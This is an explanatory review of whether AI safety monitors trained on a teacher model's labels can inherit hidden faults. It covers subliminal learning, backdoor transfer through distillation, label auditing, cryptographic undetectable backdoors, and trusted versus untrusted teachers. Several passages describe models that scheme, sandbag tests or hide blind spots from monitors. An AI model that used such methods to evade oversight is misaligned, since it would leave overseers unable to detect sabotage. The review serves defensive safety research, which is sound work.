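Nief and colleagues studied a different variable. They kept the teacher and student the same and changed the way the student was fine-tuned. Most experiments on subliminal learning in open models use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, a cheap method that freezes the original weights $W_0$ and trains a small addition to them:

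$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA .$$

Here $\alpha$ is a scaling factor unrelated to the earlier $\alpha$, and the rank $r$ sets the size of the two thin matrices $B$ and $A$. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million weights, but a rank-8 LoRA adapter for it has only 16,000.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect first rose and then fell as the adapter's rank increased. When the teacher's favourite animal was the wolf, the untrained model named it in 8.9% of answers, compared with 20.8% for a student with a rank-8 adapter, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, produced no effect. Nief and colleagues therefore call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA. In their view, an adapter of the right size can't easily memorise the teacher's numbers, so it learns a shortcut that also produces the preference.

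The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The rank-32 student, which had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when tested with that prompt but in 12.9% when the researchers tested it with an empty system prompt. This drop is less reassuring for monitors than for chatbots, because a developer will normally run a monitor with the same prompt it had in training.

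The two studies disagree directly only about full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues found transfer with it in Pythia-160M, so LoRA can't be essential. The difference may come partly from how they measured the effect. Tang and colleagues read the animal's probability from the model, while Nief and colleagues counted how often the animal appeared in the answers, which can miss a small rise in that probability. Their models also differed. Pythia-160M only continues text, while Qwen2.5-7B is about 40 times as large and was trained as a chat assistant.

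The amount of training data probably matters too. Nief and colleagues used 10,000 examples per dataset. GreaterWrong's *Subliminal learning*, an index of forum posts on the subject, lists a July 2026 result that the effect occurs at every LoRA rank with the right learning rate and enough data. If so, the rise and fall with rank results from one particular set of training choices. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that regularization, a common way to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, can strengthen the effect.

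Hu and colleagues offer the best evidence that data can carry a trait even when the student doesn't acquire it. They searched for the system prompt that would make a model most likely to produce a given set of numbers. The search recovered a prompt naming the right animal even from some datasets that had not changed the student. When they trained students differently on those datasets, some acquired the preference.

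The dispute is therefore mostly about how strong the effect is and when it occurs. Hidden faults can pass from teacher to student, most strongly between copies of the same model, and small changes in training can make the effect appear or disappear. A developer who doesn't find it in one experiment can't assume it will be absent elsewhere, but can reasonably expect it to be weaker when the teacher and student come from different base models.

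### What kind of trait can pass

Researchers have more than one explanation of how a preference gets into the numbers. Blank and colleagues argue that an instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and that the student learns to reproduce this shift because doing so helps it predict the numbers. The shift then affects the student's answers about animals. This would explain simple preferences well, but it doesn't account for the digit classifier. When they let a student network learn only constant shifts, its accuracy on digits stayed close to 10%.

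*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) instead emphasises accidental connections in a model's weights. It reports that adding the same random noise to the teacher and the student made the transfer considerably stronger. Accidental connections differ from one model to another, so this account fits the advantage that same-model pairs have.

Students can pick up traits more complicated than a preference. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students learned to count letters better and to apply an arbitrary rule that turned four whole numbers into four others. The original model did worse than the students at both tasks with every system prompt the researchers tried, including prompts with up to 128 worked examples of the rule. The study also found that backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger, can pass subliminally.

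A student can also pick up a different trait from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers one of 30 traits in a category such as colours or cities, then measured how much each of the 30 strengthened in the student. In 75.3% of cases, some other trait strengthened more than the teacher's. For instance, a teacher that loved emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. Chance alone would put another trait first in 97% of cases (29 out of 30), so the transfer was still far from random. But someone who checked a student only for the teacher's exact fault could miss a closely related one.

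Subliminal learning also has to change a monitor's verdicts before it causes harm, for example by making the monitor more tolerant of deception. A monitor that has inherited a love of owls may still flag sabotage well. Most of these experiments didn't measure whether the inherited trait had this kind of effect.

### A safer student with its teacher's backdoor

*Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (Luo, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to a developer's situation, because its students were learning to be safe. They learned by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers instead of copying the teacher's, and the teacher's probabilities show it which words to favour. The teachers almost always refused harmful requests, except when a request contained a trigger. The students had no backdoor at the start, and a small share of their training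 prompts contained the trigger.

In each of the first pairs, the teacher and student had the same size and the same base model, from the Qwen2.5 family. When 3% of the prompts contained the trigger, the student with 3 billion parameters complied with about 67% of harmful requests that included the trigger, and the student with 7 billion complied with about 50%. Without the trigger, both complied with fewer than 5%, which was less than before the training. A developer who tested these students only on harmful requests without the trigger would have concluded that the distillation had made them safer.

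The backdoor passed less easily to students smaller than their teachers. At the same 3% share, it hardly appeared when a 3-billion-parameter teacher trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student, or when a 7-billion-parameter teacher trained a 3-billion-parameter one. At a 10% share, these students complied with about 98% and 52% of triggered requests, respectively. Longer training also brought out the backdoor at some shares where it had at first been nearly absent. A difference in size therefore seems to delay the transfer more than prevent it. All the models came from one family, so the study can't show what would happen with an unrelated student.

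This case has more in common with training on wrong labels than with subliminal learning, since the teacher was reliable on most cases and consistently wrong on a particular class of them. It isn't a pure case of subliminal learning because the training data contained the trigger, and the teacher's guidance on those prompts was bad. A distilled monitor could acquire a similar fault. If its teacher judged transcripts correctly except when they had some unusual feature, the monitor could pass every test that lacked the feature. Luo and colleagues did not train monitors, so this is an inference.

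### Bare verdicts and written rationales

A developer can train a student on the teacher's verdicts alone, or also on its probabilities and written rationales. If a hidden trait changes none of the teacher's verdicts on the training cases, a student trained only on those verdicts can't inherit it, because a teacher without the trait would have produced the same data. Probabilities and rationales may still carry the trait, since it can move a probability from 0.93 to 0.91, or change the wording of an explanation, without changing any verdict.

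Verdicts also contain much less information than a list of numbers from a teacher, which can encode hundreds of bits according to *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026). A choice between two labels carries at most one bit, and the average is about 0.29 bits if only 5% of the labels are "harmful".

A teacher's preference can pass to a student even when the teacher provides only one bit per example. In Magistrali and colleagues' experiment, the student and the judge were both copies of Qwen2.5-7B. The student, which had no special preference, wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. The judge, which had been told to love an animal, picked the best and worst lists, and the student was trained on that choice. The student's preference for the animal rose, and it fell when the researchers reversed the judge's choices. The effect was clearer for cats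 and lions than for pandas.

The trait was unusually likely to affect the results of this experiment. The lists were all meaningless, so only the judge's slight leanings could decide between them. The researchers also calculated how much more likely each list was with the instruction to love the animal than without it, instead of asking the judge for a verdict in words. This isolates the effect of the trait. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that a subtraction like this removes 96–99.6% of the judge's total effect in their set-up.

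Kim and Choi trained students on the judge's whole score. The students, which had 1 to 2 billion parameters, wrote lists of made-up words or numbers, and a judge scored each list. Kim and Choi ran 48 versions of the experiment, two of which failed a validity check, and established transfer in 17. The effect was very small. In a typical successful version, the odds of the student favouring one animal over another differed by about 7% between two opposed judges, and the students' actual answers barely changed. The judge in these versions was the student's own base model. They detected no transfer with judges from another model family. They also tried judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and some of those preferences did show up in the students' answers.

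Zhang and Chen's experiment with small networks is closer to the way a monitor trains, because the student learned from the teacher's outputs on an ordinary classification task. They first trained a network to recognise both handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. They then made a faulty teacher by training a copy to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the clean network and learned only from the teacher's scores for digits. To predict how much of the fault would pass, Zhang and Chen used the ratio

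$$\chi = \frac{g \cdot \Delta_{\text{visible}}}{g \cdot \Delta_T} ,$$

where $g$ is the direction in the weights that affects the fault, $\Delta_T$ is the teacher's change, and $\Delta_{\text{visible}}$ is the part of it that a student could reconstruct from the digit scores. In the example with two weights, $\chi$ was 0.5 in the first case, 0 when the output depended only on $a$, and −0.5 when the habit moved the wrong way.

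For the convolutional networks, a common design for images, $\chi$ was about zero and the student picked up almost none of the fault. For a very narrow network of a simpler design, $\chi$ was 0.11 and the student made the swap about 41% as often as its teacher. Wider networks of that design passed on less. A simulated quantum network, the paper's main subject, passed on nearly all of the fault. The students were trained to match a full set of scores, so bare verdicts would presumably have passed on even less of the fault. However, these networks are tiny, and recognising digits has little in common with judging an agent's behaviour.

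Rationales are more exposed. Zhao and Zhong found that preferences could pass from teacher to student through worked maths solutions and computer code, which resemble a rationale more than a list of numbers does. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning in all eight new tasks it tested and describes a method for preventing it. However, Prasanna and colleagues note that most earlier work tested simple traits, such as a liking for an animal. That work is therefore weak evidence about complex behaviours that a model hides on purpose.

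None of these experiments compared two monitors trained on the same misaligned teacher, one on its verdicts and the other on its rationales. The evidence suggests that the monitor trained on verdicts would inherit less of any trait that the verdicts didn't reveal. For the deliberative monitors, the risk of subliminal learning is probably modest, because they were open models such as Qwen and their teacher was Gemini. They are more likely to have absorbed a fault by imitating Gemini's reasons.

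Dropping the rationales would weaken the deliberative monitors, which improved mostly by learning from them. It also wouldn't fix systematic errors in the teacher's verdicts. If the teacher labels a class of sabotage harmless, the student can learn that mistake from one-word verdicts alone.

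## Can bad labels be found without trusting the teacher?

A developer who suspects systematic errors in the teacher's labels can look for them before training a monitor. The simplest method is a random audit, in which someone who doesn't rely on the teacher judges a random sample of the cases again. If a fraction $e$ of the labels is false, then $n$ independent checks all miss the problem with probability

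$$(1-e)^n .$$

If a small fraction $e$ of the labels is false, the developer needs about $3/e$ random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one false label. The 3 arises because the chance of finding none must be 5%, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If one label in a thousand is false, the audit needs about 3,000 checks, which take 100 hours at two minutes each. If one in a million is false, it needs about three million, which would take one person about 50 years of full-time work.

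The same formula limits how high the error rate could be when an audit finds no errors. Medical researchers use it for small trials in which none of the $n$ patients has had a particular side effect. According to *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. An audit that finds no errors in 300 labels is therefore consistent with an error rate of up to 1%, which would mean nearly 1,000 false labels in a training set of 97,000.

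A dangerous fault could be much rarer than that. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in models of every size they tested, although these documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The documents contained a trigger phrase rather than false labels, but an audit would need almost two million checks to find false labels that were equally rare.

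### Knowing where to check

Most of this effort is needed because the developer doesn't know where to look. With a threshold of 50%, a monitor usually learns to miss a type of sabotage only if more than half of the labels for that type are false. Five random checks within that type have about a 97% chance of finding a false label. A developer who sorted the training set into 200 types could check them all with 1,000 judgements, however rare each type was.

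Choosing the types is difficult. Suppose the teacher excuses tampering with safety tests but not with other tests, and the developer has put all test tampering in one group. If 5% of the labels in that group are false, checking five labels will turn up a false one only 23% of the time. A student that can recognise safety tests will still learn to excuse tampering with them. The developer also has to sort the cases without relying on the teacher's categories, because a teacher that calls an act harmless may file it under routine maintenance.

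### Whether the checker can judge the case

The $3/e$ rule assumes that a checker who sees a false label will recognise it. If the checker recognises only a fraction $r$ of false labels, the audit needs about $3/(re)$ checks. If the checker shares the teacher's blind spot, $r$ is zero and no number of checks is enough.

For subtle sabotage, $r$ may be low even for experts with plenty of help. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) report that human reviewers did little better than chance at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones and fully identified only 17% of the sabotage. The best AI models did somewhat better. If label checkers recognised only 17% of false labels, an audit for one false label in a thousand would take about 18,000 checks instead of 3,000.

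Checkers also reject some correct labels. If they reject 2% of them, an audit of 3,000 cases will produce about 60 mistaken objections and at most three valid ones. Someone then has to tell them apart, and expert judgement is likely to be least reliable on those cases.

### Cases with known answers

A developer can get around the shortage of expert judgement by building test cases whose correct label is certain. For example, a researcher could insert an act of sabotage into an honest agent's transcript and check whether the teacher labels the result harmful. This can expose a teacher that is incompetent or consistently lenient on the types of sabotage the researcher thought to insert.

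Matched pairs, like the ones OpenAI built to test Astra, can also expose some kinds of bias. In one version of a transcript, the agent might disable a log that people use to oversee AI systems, and in the other, an equally important log unrelated to AI. A teacher that excused only the first would be judging acts that weaken AI oversight more leniently. But constructed cases can't reveal a blind spot for a method of sabotage that their designers never imagined, and a capable teacher may recognise that the cases are staged.

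Known answers also help a developer estimate how many errors there are among cases that nobody has checked. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small labelled sample to measure a judge's true and false positive rates, then allows for them in a statistical test on a much larger unlabelled set. The basic correction is simple. If the judge flags a share $s$ of the new cases, and $a$ and $b$ are its true and false positive rates, then the real share of harmful cases is about

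$$\pi = \frac{s-b}{a-b} .$$

On its benchmark, Llama Guard flagged 73.6% of harmful prompts and 4.8% of harmless ones. If it flagged 10% of a new batch, about 7.6% of the batch would be harmful, and it would have missed roughly two harmful prompts in every hundred. The developer learns roughly how many labels are wrong, but not which ones. The estimate also assumes that the new cases resemble those with known answers. If the new batch includes a type of harm that the teacher never flags and that is missing from the labelled sample, the formula will count those cases as harmless.

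The test is circular if the known answers come from a model related to the teacher. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a test set in which human experts scored only 15 of the 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39.

A developer also can't easily get more precise estimates from a small number of human labels by combining them with a model's predictions, because the gain depends on how well the model predicts what the humans would say. If its predictions explain a share $R^2$ of the variation in human ratings, a simple correction can reduce the uncertainty of an estimate by at most $1-\sqrt{1-R^2}$. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared AI judges with workers' own ratings and found that $R^2$ was never above 0.085, so the largest possible reduction was about 4.3%. Workers' ratings vary a lot from person to person, so a teacher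 might predict expert verdicts on sabotage much better. But its predictions would not help within its own blind spot, where the developer most needs them.

### Outcomes that anyone can verify

Developers can test some labels against what happened after the agent finished. If an agent reported that its code passed every test, a developer can run the tests again. If it said it had made a backup, the developer can check whether the backup exists. Checks like these expose a teacher that has accepted false reports, faulty code or missing data, without anyone having to interpret the transcript.

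They are less useful for judging intent, since a failed test may result from an honest mistake. They also can't show whether a label is correct until the damage appears. A hidden flaw in a program might do nothing for months, and a weakened safety experiment might produce a reassuring result, leaving nobody with a reason to repeat it.

### Disagreement between teachers

When two teachers give opposite labels to the same case, a developer can tell that one of them is wrong without knowing the right answer. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this reasoning to build an alarm. A program works out which combinations of scores the judges could have earned, given how they agreed and disagreed. If no possible combination has every judge meeting the required standard, at least one judge must have failed it. "Misaligned" in the title means only that a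 judge falls short of that standard, whatever the reason.

The simplest case can be worked out by hand. Suppose two teachers each label the same 1,000 transcripts, and the developer requires each to be at least 95% accurate, which allows 50 errors each. If they disagree on 120 transcripts, they have made at least 120 errors in total, so at least one of them has made 60 or more. This alarm can't be false, but it doesn't identify which teacher is at fault. If they disagree on 100 transcripts or fewer, both might meet the standard, so there is no alarm.

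Disagreement is also a good guide to which transcripts humans should check. Reviewing the 120 disputed transcripts would expose every error that only one teacher made, with far less work than reviewing all 1,000. It would miss the errors both teachers share, because those produce no disagreement. The methods that Hossain and colleagues tested for dealing with shared errors needed about 100 trusted labels, and a systematic bias in those labels could distort the results.

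### A game between an attacker and a defender

Theorists have asked whether a defender could catch a very rare fault even if an adversary had designed it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1, as a labeller does when it calls a transcript harmless or harmful. The game has four steps:

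1. The attacker picks an original function $f$ from some class of functions, and a distribution from which the inputs will come.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger, $x^*$.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and picks a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

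For labelling, we can think of $f$ as an honest teacher, $f^*$ as a teacher with a narrow blind spot, and the trigger as an act that $f^*$ mislabels. The defender gets a complete description of the function it receives and can see the function's answers on as many random inputs as it likes. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. A defence succeeds with a given confidence if it wins at least that often against every attacker, and a defender who guesses wins half the time.

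The defender can win the game only if the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input where the functions differ. Either function could then be the original, and the defender would have no way to tell which one was.

### What the defender can do with unlimited computation

Without limits on computing power, the result depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The class of rules that flag every score above some cut-off has a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off can flag the lower of two scores and pass the higher. The VC dimension of a neural network is roughly comparable to its number of parameters, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive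 alignment*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues did this work.

Writing $d$ for the VC dimension, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can therefore win almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

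The winning method is a form of distillation. The defender collects about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs with the suspect function's answers, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the answer on the input in question. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the result differs from the suspect function's answer, the defender concludes that the input is the trigger.

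Distillation works as a defence here, even though students readily copy their teachers' consistent mistakes, because the mistake is too rare for most of the students to encounter. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, each sample contains 200,000 inputs, so about 82% of samples include no altered answer. With a VC dimension of 1,000, the proof guarantees that the defender wins about 98% of the time, given enough repetitions.

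The vote in this defence outweighs only very rare errors, so it fails on the common ones that an audit would find. For a network with a billion parameters, the theorem guarantees a win only if the fault affects far fewer than one input in a billion. An audit of 3,000 cases reliably finds faults that affect at least one case in a thousand. Neither method offers a guarantee for faults between these two rates, though ARC points out that learning often works better in practice than such bounds suggest.

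ARC also argues that a hidden tendency to misbehave would have to be very rare on training inputs, because training would otherwise remove it. This argument doesn't apply to a teacher's labels, because nobody corrects the teacher as it labels. Its mistakes can therefore be common, as long as the developer doesn't notice them.

### What the defender can do in a reasonable time

The method behind that theorem takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also consider defenders limited to polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They prove that such a defender can win, for small enough $\varepsilon$, whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from random examples.

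However, the defender can't win in general if the class includes every Boolean circuit of polynomial size, which would make it about as expressive as neural networks. This result relies on two assumptions from cryptography. The first is that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that an efficient program can scramble circuits so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two circuits with identical behaviour a scrambled one came from.

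The attacker starts with a circuit whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key, and scrambles it. To add the backdoor, the attacker removes the part of the key that determines the answer on the trigger, hard-codes the opposite answer, and scrambles the result. The two circuits differ on a single input, and an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, but trained networks are hard to interpret and may be scrambled in a looser sense.

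Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree takes an input through a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, which holds the answer. On uniformly random inputs, the defender can win by counting the questions on the path to the leaf. Suppose the original and backdoored trees differ on no more than about one input in a trillion. In at least one of them, the trigger's path must then have at least about 20 questions, because if both paths were shorter, the trees would disagree on more inputs than that. But in a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a thousand has a path that long. A long path is therefore good evidence of a backdoor, and the defender finds it without training a new model. Christiano and colleagues hope for similar defences that examine how a network reached its answer, but they have few examples so far.

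### Undetectable backdoors

The defender in this game gets a particular input to examine, and without one the task can be impossible. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on past applications, but the company could have added a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by slightly altering the application.

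If one-way functions exist, the company can do this to any model by adding a hidden check for a digital signature. An investigator who can only submit inputs and read the answers cannot efficiently find any input on which the altered model differs from the original.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger result for certain networks with one hidden layer of random features. Even an investigator who sees all the weights and the training data can't efficiently distinguish a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The company runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers. One version of the proof assumes that certain lattice problems, which also underlie some modern encryption, are hard to solve. Another assumes the same of a problem about finding a hidden pattern in random data.

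*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this to a class of deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix. The backdoored models are so statistically similar to ones without a backdoor that even someone with unlimited computing power couldn't reliably tell them apart. The backdoor's owner can find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical, and could use this to get a harmful input past a detector.

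Goldwasser and colleagues also propose a defence that works without detecting the backdoor. The bank could make several copies of each application, add different random noise to each copy, and average the model's answers, so that a small alteration no longer changes the result. This works only if the noise is larger than the alteration. It probably wouldn't help much with a monitor that misses a whole type of sabotage, because the monitor would miss the noisy copies too.

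### A teacher that controls only the labels

These attackers control the model's weights or the random numbers used in training, whereas a teacher may control only the labels. Suppose the teacher uses a secret rule to choose which cases to label falsely, and the student learns the rule from those labels. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a developer could then recover the rule too. Because the student's training procedure can learn the rule from examples, the developer could run it on as many examples as the student had, each correctly marked as fitting the rule or not.

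Kaneko tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker trained a model to give a fixed response to lists of 16 numbers that fitted a secret rule, and the defender tried to learn the rule from the same number of marked examples. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models applied it to new lists with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a random combination of all 16 numbers, both sides did no better than chance. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

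This helps a developer, but only if they have those marked examples. To mark a case as mislabelled by the teacher, someone has to know the correct label, so the theorem doesn't remove the need for an independent check. It shows that once a developer has enough representative examples of a blind spot, cryptography can't keep the rest of it hidden. The proof also assumes that the secret rule affects training only through the labels, so it doesn't cover an attacker who designs the training inputs around the rule, as a teacher might if it also wrote the transcripts.

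### Asking the untrusted model for help

A developer who can't trust a powerful model might still be able to use it. *Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI*, a LessWrong post, changes the backdoor game to allow this. The human wants a copy of a trusted function $g$, which could stand for a person's considered judgement. An untrusted AI supplies $f$, the supposed copy. A wrong answer on a random input $x^*$, unknown to the human, would be catastrophic.

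Before using $f$, the human can examine it, ask for $g$'s answers on chosen inputs, and question the AI. Once $f$ is in use, the human no longer has access to $g$ but can still consult the AI before deciding whether to flag an input. The human must flag $x^*$ if $f$ gets it wrong. If the AI has been honest and $f$ is a perfect copy, the human may flag at most 1% of inputs.

The post proves that a human working in polynomial time can win more than 98% of the time, as long as $g$ has a short enough description and is quick to compute. This result covers the polynomial-size circuits for which Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence exists. Both proofs use a uniformly random trigger, so the difference in results comes from the untrusted AI's help.

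In the proof, $n$ is the size of the problem, and each function in the class is described by $n^2$ bits. The human first gets $g$'s answers on $n^3$ random inputs. Let $B$ be the set of all functions in the class that match all these answers. A function that is wrong on at least $1/n$ of all inputs matches all $n^3$ answers with probability at most about $e^{-n^2}$. The class has only $2^{n^2}$ functions, so the chance that $B$ contains any such function is at most about $(2/e)^{n^2}$, which quickly becomes negligible as $n$ grows. So every function in $B$ is almost certainly right on nearly all inputs.

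$B$ may have far too many members for the human to list, so the AI has to count them and prove that the count is right. It can do this through an interactive proof, a series of random questions that a dishonest AI would almost certainly fail, however powerful it was. When a new input arrives, the AI must also prove that more than 99% of the functions in $B$ agree with $f$ on it. If the AI can't, the human flags the input. Normally, less than 1% of the functions in $B$ would agree with a wrong answer on $x^*$, so a dishonest AI would have no valid proof.

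In effect, the human uses correct labels on ordinary cases to check an answer on a case that nobody has labelled. But the method is far from practical. The proof's bound on false flags reaches 1% only when $n$ is 10,000, which requires a trillion correct answers from $g$. The AI would also have to count the functions in an astronomically large class and supply a proof for every input after deployment. The post's list of the method's weaknesses includes these computations, the continuing need for the AI, and the assumption that $x^*$ is random.

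### How far a random trigger resembles a chosen blind spot

A scheming teacher would choose its blind spot deliberately, picking acts that served its aims and preferably ones that people find hard to judge. The voting method and the safe-distillation proof both rely on functions that are right about most inputs, and those functions are probably right about a random trigger. Suppose that every function in the vote is wrong about the same 0.1% of cases. A random trigger would be one of those cases once in a thousand games, but a teacher that knew which cases they were could choose one every time, and every function would then vote for the false label.

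Christiano and colleagues recognise this problem. They study backdoors because a model might behave well in training and badly when it sees signs that training is over. The model's own reasoning would then determine the trigger, so the trigger needn't be random. ARC adds that a new model trained from scratch might develop the same hidden tendency, in which case a vote among new models wouldn't expose it.

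Accidental blind spots aren't random either, since they tend to occur where correct examples are scarce. A newly trained function is likely to be unreliable in the same places. The random trigger fits best when a fault depends on something arbitrary, such as a code phrase. But copies of a teacher that can't communicate with each other are more likely to settle on an obvious rule than on a code phrase. The vote might miss such a rule, but a few checks on labels of that type could catch it if someone could judge them correctly.

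Other versions of the game give the attacker more choice. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) lets the attacker pick specific inputs but not the distribution they come from, and proves that a defence exists for every task with a bounded VC dimension. Its results can't be compared directly with those of Christiano and colleagues, because the two games restrict the attacker differently. ARC suggests letting the attacker choose the trigger as long as it meets some condition that takes a lot of compute to check, or giving the defender a record of the attacker's computation.

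That record could matter a great deal. In the construction with scrambled circuits, a defender with the attacker's original key could easily find the trigger. A developer who runs the teacher can save every prompt, probability and line of written reasoning behind its labels, which is more than the defender gets in the original game. But the written reasoning may leave out what determined a label, and nobody can yet read the rest of the teacher's computation well enough to find bad labels the way the key reveals the trigger.

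## Choosing who supplies the labels: trusted and untrusted models

A developer who can't reliably find bad labels can instead choose more carefully where the labels come from. Researchers usually frame this as a choice between trusted models, which their developers are confident aren't scheming, and untrusted models, which are so capable that their developers can't rule out scheming.

"Trusted" and "untrusted" describe the developers' evidence about a model rather than the model's aims. Developers may class a model as untrusted even though it is perfectly aligned. Calling a model trusted rules out only hidden aims, so the model may still be careless, biased or openly misaligned. For example, a small model that approves faulty code half the time still counts as trusted. A model can also lose its trusted status without changing, if a new test shows that it is more capable than its developers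 thought.

### Grounds for trust

Developers usually trust a model because they think it is too weak to scheme successfully. To do so, it would have to plan, understand how people oversee it, and keep up a consistent pretence over many sessions. If it can't do these things, its developers don't need to know its aims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) extends this reasoning to very capable models, but also lists ways the reasoning could be wrong. The models may already be better at undermining oversight than Anthropic believes, or the relevant capabilities may change suddenly with scale.

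Developers use tests to judge how weak a model is, and a capable model might do badly on them on purpose. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports Anthropic's concern that a misaligned model could underperform to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce the monitoring it faces. This is less of a worry with the weakest models, because underperforming convincingly takes skill.

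A model's origin, including how its developer trained it, can also be a reason to trust it. A developer could use another company's model to supply the labels. That model would be more independent, because it is less likely to share the faults of the developer's own. But it may be just as capable of scheming, so coming from another company does not make it trusted.

Good test results are the third ground, and they become less convincing as models get better at recognising tests. According to Kumari, Anthropic thinks its models may do this more consistently than researchers believe. Tests can also miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* summarises a later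 study in which models that often reasoned about the test they might be in respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, the opposite of what most people would expect. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though it did not accurately predict their behaviour.

Anthropic combines these grounds to argue that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Three of its four arguments concern origin and the fourth concerns test results. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They are stronger together only if they would fail for different reasons, but a model that was good at recognising tests might undermine several of them, because confidence in earlier models came partly from similar tests.

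### Four sources of labels

A developer who accepts the distinction can get labels in four main ways:

| Source of the labels | Main assumption | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted, weaker model alone | The model can recognise the harm | Accuracy on hard cases | Harm too subtle for the model |
| An untrusted model, with trusted models or people checking | Checking is easier than labelling | Checkers' time | Errors that the checkers can't see |
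| A model from another developer | Its faults differ from those of the monitored model | Sharing private transcripts, or using an open model | Mistakes common to most strong models |
| The previous generation, once trusted | Each generation can vet the next | Fresh testing every time | A fault that gets through once and then spreads |

Using a trusted, weaker model removes the second premise of the circularity argument, because the developer no longer suspects the model that supplies the labels. But weaker models tend to be less accurate. When Storf and colleagues tested monitors for scheming, the smaller commercial models did worse than the large ones. A developer can measure a weak model's honest mistakes on cases with known answers, but many of those mistakes will be on subtle cases, and sabotage by a capable scheming model would probably be subtle too.

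How much accuracy the developer gives up depends on how quickly skill at catching misbehaviour grows with general ability, compared with skill at hiding it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured both in four games between language models, with an overseer on one side and an adversary on the other. In Mafia, five villagers tried to work out which player was secretly eliminating them. In the other games, a judge heard two models debate a question, a reviewer looked for flaws planted in computer programs, and a monitor in a simulated story tried to stop an AI from escaping.

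Stronger overseers did better in all four games. Greater capability helped adversaries less than overseers in Mafia, and hardly at all in the debates and the escape story. It helped adversaries more than overseers only in planting flaws in programs, mainly because more of the stronger models' flaws worked. A working flaw was no more likely to get past the reviewer when a stronger model had written it. These results support using the strongest judge that the developer can trust. However, the players were models of GPT-4o's generation acting out a role, so the results are a poor guide to how well the models of late 2026 could deceive an overseer.

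### Checking an untrusted model's labels

A developer can still benefit from a large untrusted model's ability by having it write the labels and having a separate checker review them. This works best when the model has to support each label with evidence. For example, if it labels a deletion harmless because the file was a duplicate, even a weak checker can compare the two files.

A verdict of "harmful" is much easier to check than one of "harmless". The teacher can support "harmful" by pointing to a particular act, and the checker has to judge only that act. To confirm "harmless", the checker has to rule out harm anywhere in the transcript, including in acts the teacher didn't mention. Checking is therefore better at removing false alarms than at finding the missed cases that would give a monitor a blind spot.

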